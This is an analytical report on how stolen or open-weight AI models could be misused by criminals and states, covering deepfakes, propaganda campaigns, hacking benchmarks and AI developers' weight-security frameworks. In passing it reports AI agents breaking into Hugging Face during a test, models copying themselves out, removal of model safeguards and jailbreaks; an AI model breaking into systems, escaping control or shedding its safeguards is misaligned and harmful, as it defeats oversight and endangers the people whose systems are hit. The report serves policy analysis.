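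AI Forensics, a European non-profit, measured the demand with a decoy in the summer of 2026, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. It put an image-editing tool on Hugging Face that recorded requests but produced no pictures. The tool was obscure and wasn't labelled as sexual, but it received 1,081 requests in a week, and 73 per cent of them were sexual. Of those sexual requests, 6.7 per cent, or about 53, targeted a minor. These people were using a public website that could record their requests, so people running an image generator at home may ask for worse.

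Most published evidence of AI use in fraud and malware concerns closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment fraud, fake romances and police impersonation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecasts that AI will make intrusions more effective and that freely available models will let more people attempt them. One of the few documented cases of malware that relies on an open model came from hackers linked to a state. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025 that malware sent to government officials queried Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for commands to run. The team suspected a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence.

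Two American security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers left open to outsiders and running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. They wanted to observe open models in use without relying on developers' records. They found about 175,000 such computers in 130 countries. They could read the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave for roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those instructions could enable harmful activity. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards.

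The 7.5 per cent figure describes how owners had set up their models and doesn't show that anyone committed a crime. It also applies to only a quarter of the models the researchers saw, so they had evidence of a harmful setup for only about 2 per cent of the total. The share among criminals' own machines is unknown, because a careful criminal wouldn't leave his server open to the internet. But other criminals can use an open server to run their requests at the owner's expense.

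### Why most documented cases involve closed models

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. This is partly because developers can report only the misuse they see, and they can't see how a model is used on a criminal's own computer. If this were the only reason, criminals might be using open models far more than closed ones without anyone noticing.

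The trade in stolen accounts suggests that many criminals prefer closed models, since they would have little reason to pay for accounts that may be closed at any moment if a free model worked as well. Google's researchers found sellers on underground markets offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which relays a Financial Times report. The best ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month. The largest discount would cut that to $6, less than a third of the price of Abliteration.ai's uncensored models. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer closes the account.

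Closed models are also easier to use. A fraudster with a stolen password needs no hardware or technical skill, and the developer's safeguards may do little to stop him, because a request to write a friendly message or debug a program looks innocent. Open models are much cheaper for the same work at list prices, but a fraudster using a stolen account doesn't pay those prices.

Sexual images of children are different because the major closed models refuse to make them, and an ordinary home computer can run an open image generator that is good enough. Offenders have therefore had both a reason and a means to use open models instead. The criminals most likely to want a stolen model are therefore probably those whose requests the best closed models reliably block and whom open models can't yet help.

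LB.ua reports that criminal gangs and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own AI models there, so that the victim pays for the computing. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that one case involved Chinese cyber spies. The intruders could not have installed a closed model such as ChatGPT without its weights, so they were presumably running open models. Hijacking servers spared them the expense of hardware, which anyone running a stolen model would also face.

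### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open model matches and counting the months between their release dates. The research organisation Epoch AI put it at about four months overall in May 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to eight months. In 2024, Epoch's estimate ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

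For cybercrime, the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models matters most. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early to mid-2025. AISI and the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), independently matched GLM-5.2 with the same closed model on hacking.

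AISI cautioned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would also match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released it only to selected defenders because it could build complete attacks on its own. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

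| Open model | Closed model it matched | Test | Gap | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Attacks on a browser engine | About 4 months | Anthropic |

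Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous, but no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's ability. Zhipu's own results were at least as favourable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models in Zhipu's test of finding known flaws, though it trailed them at turning flaws into attacks.

By then, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on flaws in the same browser engine. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the best American models could take full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases (49 per cent), and Kimi K3 in none. If the two sets of tests are comparable, GLM-5.3's 12 per cent was still far below the best models' 49 per cent.

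Even so, GLM-5.3 makes real attacks affordable for people with little money. Anthropic's researchers gave its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of its own work and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Criminals can use known flaws because they often attack victims who have been slow to install updates.

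### Where the comparison breaks down

Criminals could do far more with a stolen frontier model than they do with open models today, because small improvements in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time would complete the whole attack 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). At 99 per cent per step, it would succeed 72 per cent of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but tests also show a gap. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also finds that the best closed models are clearly better at sustaining an operation and recovering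 from setbacks.

A criminal with a stolen model could also start searching software for flaws earlier than one who waited for an open model. For several months after April, Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, which gave developers a chance to fix them before GLM-5.3 came out. A criminal who had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. His advantage would have lasted only about four months, but the fewest flaws had been fixed during that period.

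Many uncensored models are small enough for one person to run at home. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, is 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming computer. A frontier-sized model might need sixteen accelerators, at about $35,000 a month. A thief could spread that cost by selling access. At Abliteration.ai's price of $20 a month, the thief would need 1,750 customers to break even, which seems possible given Muah.AI's user numbers. But each new customer would make the developer or the police more likely to find out. The strongest open models also need expensive servers, so they are not much cheaper to run than a stolen frontier model.

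If a model were stolen secretly, very few people would have it. Open models improve as criminal tools partly because thousands of hobbyists compress them, remove their refusals and publish instructions. The thieves would have to do this work themselves, so their own aims would matter more than the habits of criminals in general. If they published the weights, anyone with the hardware could use the model, and the situation would be much more like that of today's uncensored models.

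Most use of open models leaves no public trace. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse was not evidence that open models were safe. Hidden use could include serious attacks or consist mostly of the explicit role-play that developers advertise. RUSI wants Britain to settle how its investigatory powers apply to open models before serious criminals routinely use such models. When a criminal runs one on his own computer, the only record of his prompts may be on that machine, and police will see it only if they already have a reason to seize the computer.

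## Russia's and China's campaigns below the threshold of war

Governments can also run open-weight models without the developer seeing their requests, and groups linked to Russia and China appear to do this for covert propaganda. Such propaganda is a form of grey-zone action, which is meant to avoid provoking a military response. Examples include paying someone to burn down a warehouse, spreading invented scandals before another country's election, and breaking into a power company's computers to use the access later. North Korea's thefts also stop short of war, but their aim is money, while Russia and China mostly want to weaken other governments or change what they do.

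### Sabotage in Europe

On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives and a detonator turned up near Ukrainian cargo planes at Leipzig/Halle Airport, a hub for military aid to Ukraine. Specialists defused the device, and four weeks later Germany blamed Russia. *Germany blames Russia for attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (Moulson, 2026) reports Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt as saying that investigators recognised the drone's configuration, explosives and detonator from other Russian operations, and that people acting for Russian state bodies, which he didn't name, were involved. Outsiders can't check the intelligence. Russia's foreign ministry called the accusation a "far-fetched and contrived pretext", and DW's *Russia's hybrid attacks on Germany* (2026) reports that President Putin accused Germany of fabricating evidence.

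The Associated Press has tracked around 200 incidents of sabotage and other hostile activity in Europe that Western officials have blamed on Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That is a little less than one a week. The count includes arson, drone flights, cyberattacks and attempted murders, so it does not measure damage. It also relies on officials' accusations, which may be wrong in some cases and miss other incidents. Putin denied in May that Russia was waging such a campaign and challenged the agency to "name one proven fact".

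Saboteurs who fly drones can hide among people who fly them for more innocent reasons. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, reports that German air traffic controllers recorded 145 incidents of unauthorised drone activity at or near airports in the first half of 2026. In most cases the authorities could identify neither the operator nor the motive.

None of the evidence Dobrindt described involved AI. He said the planning was expert but "low-level" agents seemed to have carried out the operation. A model might have helped with the planning, but someone still had to get the drone to the planes.

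### Storm-1516

AI plays a larger part in Russian propaganda. In 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, analysed 77 operations by Storm-1516, a Russian network active since at least August 2023. VIGINUM thinks the network's main aim is to discredit Ukraine's government so that Western countries stop sending aid. It also attacks European politicians around elections. The network spreads staged videos, sometimes with amateur actors, and deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people.

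Apostol (2025), in *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025*, reports that a Russian disinformation network added 300 fake websites that year. The count comes from the American security company Recorded Future, which calls the network CopyCop. Recorded Future also found that the network wrote articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, which it ran on its own servers. Russia routinely denies interfering in other countries' elections.

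Days before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the network's false corruption claims about the pro-European government had drawn 17 million views on X, according to *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views* (Maitland, Lee and Roache, 2025). Moldova has only about 2.4 million people, so most of those views were probably repeats or came from abroad. The governing party kept its majority, but the view count can't show whether it would have done better without the campaign.

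Getting the right person to repeat a story may matter more than generating more articles. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, notes that Western politicians, especially on the far right, have repeated some of Storm-1516's stories. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-generated posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

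A more elaborate Russian campaign reached fewer people. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts and logos, but relied mostly on plagiarism for the institute's website. Investigators checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. One article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), typical posts got few views, although related Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

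### What the GoLaxy documents describe

The best evidence about a Chinese propaganda contractor comes from 399 leaked pages on GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made them public in August 2025. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that an employee angry about pay and conditions appears to have leaked them.

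GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System" (GoPro) that follows political debates, profiles individuals and writes messages to influence them. The company claims to have profiled 117 current and former members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. In Hong Kong, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and then spread messages playing down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters.

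*The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, describes GoLaxy as a company that already "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". The evidence that it does so is weaker than the evidence that it wants to. It isn't clear from the documents whether GoPro ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically, or whether the campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan changed anyone's mind. Former American officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States. Most of the dated pages are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the model that made it famous, so they can't show what GoLaxy has done with that model.

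Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that mainly helps officials monitor and steer opinion at home. She finds that people, helped by software, still run most operations and that fully autonomous systems are mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake Facebook users and was short of money. To avoid detection, each of its fake personas had to post from one device, at a stable internet address and in a fixed time zone, which made it harder to run thousands of them. Generative AI does remove one old obstacle, the shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

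GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". It removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that China's government directly controls GoLaxy, although the company's founder and a major investor are state-controlled. The government denies such campaigns in general. Its embassy in Washington told Fortune (2024) that allegations about covert websites and social media were "full of malicious speculations".

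Chinese police seem to have gone further than GoLaxy's documents can show. The user who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister also had it edit reports on what he called "cyber special operations". OpenAI concluded from these reports that the effort used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. The tactics he described included forging documents and impersonating American officials to frighten individual critics.

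| Campaign | What AI did | Output | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 | Deepfakes and website articles | 77 operations by March 2025; about 300 websites in 2025 | 17 million views of its Moldova stories |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts and logos | Posts on five platforms | Few views; more followers on Telegram |
| GoLaxy in Hong Kong | Unclear | Messages based on tracking 180,000 accounts | Not known |
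| Chinese posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices | Comments and images | Not published | No sign that they spread widely |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to judge China's operations. That argument is fair for operations meant to intimidate, since a forged document can silence a dissident without anyone else seeing it, but it is weaker for campaigns meant to sway voters.

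### Persuasion in experiments and in the world

Models can be very persuasive once someone is talking to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and world championship debaters. The models were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could earn a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

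The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce quickly. Coached experts could match a model when it was restricted to human writing speed and message length. This weakens the hope that people will see through AI propaganda because it lacks a human touch.

But the participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a propagandist has to get people to reply. As an invented example, suppose a network of fake accounts messages a million people and 1 per cent of them reply. If a human changes the minds of 2 per cent of those 10,000 people and a model changes 6 per cent, the human wins over 200 people and the model 600. But a human team that got 4 per cent of the million to reply would win over 800, even at the same 2 per cent rate. A campaign that uses a very persuasive model can therefore lose to a less persuasive human one that gets more replies.

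Profiling may also be less useful than GoLaxy's critics fear. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg with nearly 77,000 participants, found that training and instructing a model to persuade mattered more than making it larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. If that holds outside experiments, a state could get most of the persuasive benefit of a stolen frontier model by adapting an open one.

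### Why restraint about mass killing does not carry over

The things that hold states back from gas attacks restrain these campaigns much less. Assad faced airstrikes only after attacks that killed dozens of people. The Leipzig drone killed nobody, and Germany was never going to bomb Russia over a device that had not exploded. Sönke Marahrens, a security expert at the University of Kiel, told DW that nothing Russia is now doing to Germany meets the legal definition of war.

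The acts are also deniable. On 31 August 2026, a fire at WB Electronics, a Polish drone manufacturer, caused at least $4 million in damage. Prosecutors suspected foreign intelligence but named no country. Even if they prove a case against an arsonist, they may not be able to prove who paid him. A government can also deny sending a low-level recruit more easily than sending its own air force.

Thomas Schelling illustrated the tactic in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child told to stay out of the water. The child puts his feet in, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth a fight. Similarly, one warehouse fire barely affects the war in Ukraine, but years of fires, drones and false stories might make voters tire of helping Ukraine. The victim would have to risk war over a small incident to stop the next one.

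There is little taboo to deter states from covert propaganda, which is common enough that democracies use it too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit a Chinese vaccine among Filipinos.

A state can still misjudge the threshold. In 2024 an incendiary device went off at a logistics centre at Leipzig airport shortly before it would have been loaded onto a cargo plane. If each of 200 such acts had a 1 per cent chance of killing dozens of people, the chance that at least one did would be about 87 per cent. No act has since killed that many, so the true risk per act is probably lower, but the total risk grows with each act, as do the gains. German officials expect Russia to become less careful. Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul said he assumed a willingness to do "even greater damage", according to The Aviationist (2026).

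### What the responses have achieved

Germany responded to the Leipzig attempt by closing Russia's consulate in Bonn and the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin. It also promised tighter entry rules for Russians and more pressure on the tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions. Sara Nanni, a Green member of parliament, told DW she didn't think "anyone in Moscow is afraid". Others wanted Germany to send Ukraine long-range missiles. The government had to consider an election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, where harsher language might have helped a far-right party that opposes military aid to Ukraine.

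The European Union has imposed almost two dozen packages of sanctions over the war, covering roughly 3,000 people and organisations. The sabotage has continued, but nobody knows how much there would have been without the sanctions. Expulsions have had a clearer effect on Russia's methods. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in November 2022 that European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year and that Britain considered over 400 of them spies. With fewer trained officers in Europe, Russia has relied more on recruits who need little training. These recruits make more mistakes than officers but are easier to replace.

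Public exposure has not stopped Storm-1516, which ran its Moldovan campaign four months after VIGINUM published its report. The United States now does less to expose such campaigns, because the Trump administration closed the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency that warned the public about them. Detection by social media companies may have achieved more than public accusations. It forced GoLaxy to run each false identity slowly and carefully, so each one takes more time and effort.

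### What a stolen model would add

A stolen frontier model would add little to what either state can already do in propaganda. China has strong models of its own, which Russian operators can download. Generating text is also cheap. At RAND's upper figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, a conversation of 3,000 tokens would cost 1.5 cents, and a million of them would cost $15,000. Both states would do better to spend the money on accounts that people already follow.

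The secrecy of running a stolen model adds little for a state that can already run other models privately. The people behind the "cyber special operations" were already using local models and, according to CyberScoop, probably planned their campaign against Japan's prime minister with one. A stolen model would give them privacy without settling for a weaker model, but that matters only for work the weaker model does badly.

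Russia and China would most likely use a stolen model for hacking. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to the networks of some critical infrastructure operators for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. A model that could sustain long intrusions with little supervision would let the same staff maintain access to many more power and water companies. Such a model could matter more to Russia, which has skilled hackers but no model close to the frontier. Its hackers have apparently already used Claude for espionage.

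A state that deliberately keeps its attacks small is limited by what the other side will tolerate as well as by its own skill, so a stolen model would not necessarily make its attacks larger. It might use the model to break into more places and still do only minor damage in each. The danger is that it could lose control of the attacks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a test, and a government that released similar agents into a foreign power network could black out a city without intending to.

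### What groups without a state can do

Criminals already use the same methods of persuasion for money. In one Cambodian scheme that OpenAI disrupted, a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service, then passed men on to scammers who used ChatGPT to talk them into paying for a series of fake "missions". The network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. It reached them by buying targeted advertisements, which a political group could also do. Commercial firms already sell covert campaigns to anyone who pays.

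A small group can also match a state's individual acts of sabotage. In January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households, some for several days. A far-left group claimed responsibility. The arsonists used ordinary technology, and their fire did far more immediate harm than the Leipzig drone.

A small group would find it harder than a government to keep a campaign going. Police can break up the group by arresting its members, but intelligence officers in Moscow can recruit another arsonist after each arrest. Russia and China also have state media, diplomats and years of collected data to support a false story. A stolen model could improve a small group's hacking and let it write more, but it wouldn't provide the protection that lets a government keep trying for years. The group would also have less reason to stay below the threshold of war, since it may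 want to provoke the overreaction that a government is trying to avoid.

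## How AI developers choose which thieves to keep out

AI developers don't protect their models' weights equally against every thief, because the measures that might stop a government also slow down the company's researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy on what the company will do once its models have certain dangerous abilities. All three frameworks call for better protection of the weights as models become more dangerous, but they differ in how clearly they identify the attackers.

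### Anthropic's standard for small groups

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. For models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, it wanted security that non-state attackers were unlikely to beat and that states could beat only at great expense. It called this set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. (The numbers are Anthropic's own and don't correspond to RAND's security levels.)

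Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model could help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But it explained at the time that its policy required stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold. Under the policy then in force, the security measures had to leave the weights "highly protected against non-state attackers", and Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind.

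| ASL-3 had to stop | ASL-3 did not have to stop |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
| Terrorist organisations | Insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
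| Other employees | |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | |

Anthropic's security goals cover ransomware gangs but not North Korea's hackers, who choose a company and then deceive its employees one at a time. Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because, it reasoned, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

Anthropic widened its exception to cover well-placed insiders eight days before it activated ASL-3. It had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The weapons scenarios that worried the company involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards) than from theft. Also,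 few employees could steal the weights.

The first reason is weak because an employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but couldn't recall the copies. The second reason is also weak, since one employee is enough. Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was the likelier route, but a company invites suspicion when it relaxes a standard a week before it has to meet it.

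### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic included states in its weapons thresholds before it promised to stop them from stealing its models. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons, and said these models would need safeguards beyond ASL-3. Under this threshold, the state is the user who benefits from the model, whether or not it stole the weights.

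Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), a complete rewrite, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

CB-2 covers novel weapons and assumes a much more capable user. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a moderately resourced team backed by experts, and the weapon had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19 but set a stricter test of what the model must be able to do. A model now reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading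 specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top universities.

The CB-2 user is more like a better-staffed Aum Shinrikyo than like the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had its own specialists, so it would have gained less from a model that could replace a specialist.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

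| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan for security | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Show that theft won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous |
| CB-2 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research projects and monitoring of all critical AI development | Show the same for any team, including one backed by a top-tier state, again with security close to SL4 |

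For CB-2, Anthropic promises only the level of protection it already applies at CB-1. It argues that if a careful company stopped to improve its security, careless ones could overtake it, leaving the world less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now commits to delay mainly where it has a clear lead or where all its leading competitors also have strong safeguards.

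Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy requires. It delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic worries that such a model could quickly produce every other dangerous ability and upset the global balance of power. It also recommends its strictest insider controls at this threshold. They should restrain even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, whereas ASL-3 did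 not cover insiders with far less power.

In this last recommendation, Anthropic wants developers to show that a team backed by a top-tier state won't gain much from theft, but it expects security close to SL4 to be enough. That doesn't match RAND's scale, on which only SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. Anthropic's plan for research into "unprecedented levels of security" suggests it knows existing methods fall short.

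### Google's reasons for each level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommended RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for three kinds of misuse and higher levels for models that speed up AI research.

| Ability | Recommended level in 2025 | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping actors with low to medium resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | A theft could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be as capable as RAND's OC3 attackers |
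| Greatly assisting cyberattacks | SL2 | Well-resourced states might want the model, but automated defences and changes in society could limit the harm |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | SL2 | The harm would come slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially speeding up AI progress | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the weights alone are only part of what produces the speed-up |
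| Fully automating the work of any team of Google's AI researchers | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful AI |

For weapons, Google compares the people who would benefit from the model with the people who could steal it and finds little overlap. This reasoning holds only if the thief is also the user. A criminal gang with no interest in biological weapons could steal a model and sell it to someone who wants them, much as the Shadow Brokers' leak helped North Korea.

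In April 2026 Google raised the recommended level for all three misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", a level of its own that starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives examples of the extra measures:

- staff dedicated to insider risk, and background checks on people with sensitive access
- checks for tampering with the data used to train a model
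- tests in which Google's own hackers imitate well-resourced attackers
- a team that searches for intruders and can respond at any hour

Google didn't revise its reasoning when it changed the security level. It still argues that the people who would benefit most from help with weapons are unlikely to be OC3 attackers, the category in which RAND places insiders and well-resourced criminals. Yet the new level is meant to stop those attackers. The best justification for the change may be that a capable thief could pass the model to someone else, a possibility Google's reasoning leaves out.

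The new level, Security Level 2+, is also weaker than SL3 against insiders. Google says SL3 may add measures to prevent "unilateral access", in which one person can reach the weights without a colleague's approval. Under Security Level 2+, Google may therefore rely on vetting and monitoring a trusted engineer, whereas SL3 would stop him from acting alone. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the change as especially valuable now that insiders are a recognised danger, but criticises Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

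Google's security levels are recommendations, and it can accept weaker security than they call for if other models with similar abilities are no better protected. This is sensible for a single company, because a thief would steal a less protected model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, none would have a reason to strengthen its security first. Google acknowledges this problem and argues that its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

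Google also wants to stop models from copying themselves out, and it notes that the security measures used against criminals and spies help to prevent this.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The weapons levels resemble Anthropic's. A model reaches High for weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the work without human involvement.

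OpenAI requires security controls for a High model even if it never releases the model. These include giving each employee only the access the job requires, layering defences, checking suppliers' software and commissioning independent audits. For Critical models, the company promised to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls they would need. OpenAI didn't match either level to a RAND grade or to a list of thieves that its controls must stop. An auditor can check a list of controls fairly easily, but it does little to show whether the weights are safe from North Korea.

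In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level, because of its hacking ability. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*, this called for stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI described training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, adding further protections against misuse, and using monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. These measures mainly restrain users and the model itself. A thief who had copied the weights could undo the training and would escape the monitoring.

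Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its safety framework in August, as Astra approached the Critical level. The new monitoring increases computing needs by about 20 per cent, so OpenAI is evidently willing to devote substantial computing to some kinds of safety.

### Do small groups set the standard for weapons?

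Google's security for models that could be misused for weapons is meant to stop insiders and non-state groups. Google recommends the security level that RAND designed for state attackers only for models that could automate AI research. It doesn't name states in that recommendation, but few other thieves would have the computing power to exploit such a model.

Anthropic fitted the pattern until 2025 and now fits it only in part. It recommends roughly the same security for novel weapons as for automated research, so the security for weapons must now also guard against well-resourced attackers, including states. Its own commitments are closer to the old pattern, since it promises no more than ASL-3 protection for CB-2. OpenAI can't be compared with the pattern because its levels depend on what a model can do, not on who might steal it.

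Developers' security levels match the likely thieves least well for cyberattacks. Google acknowledges that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but it still recommends a security level designed to stop weaker thieves. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the evidence so far suggests that North Korea or Russia would find a stolen model most useful for hacking.

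### Why states come second

A developer might choose not to defend against theft by states because it thinks they are less likely to misuse a model or too hard to stop. None of the three companies argues that states are less likely to do harm. Google's remark about hacking suggests the opposite, and Anthropic plans for hostile states as users of its product. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says such a system could help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors".

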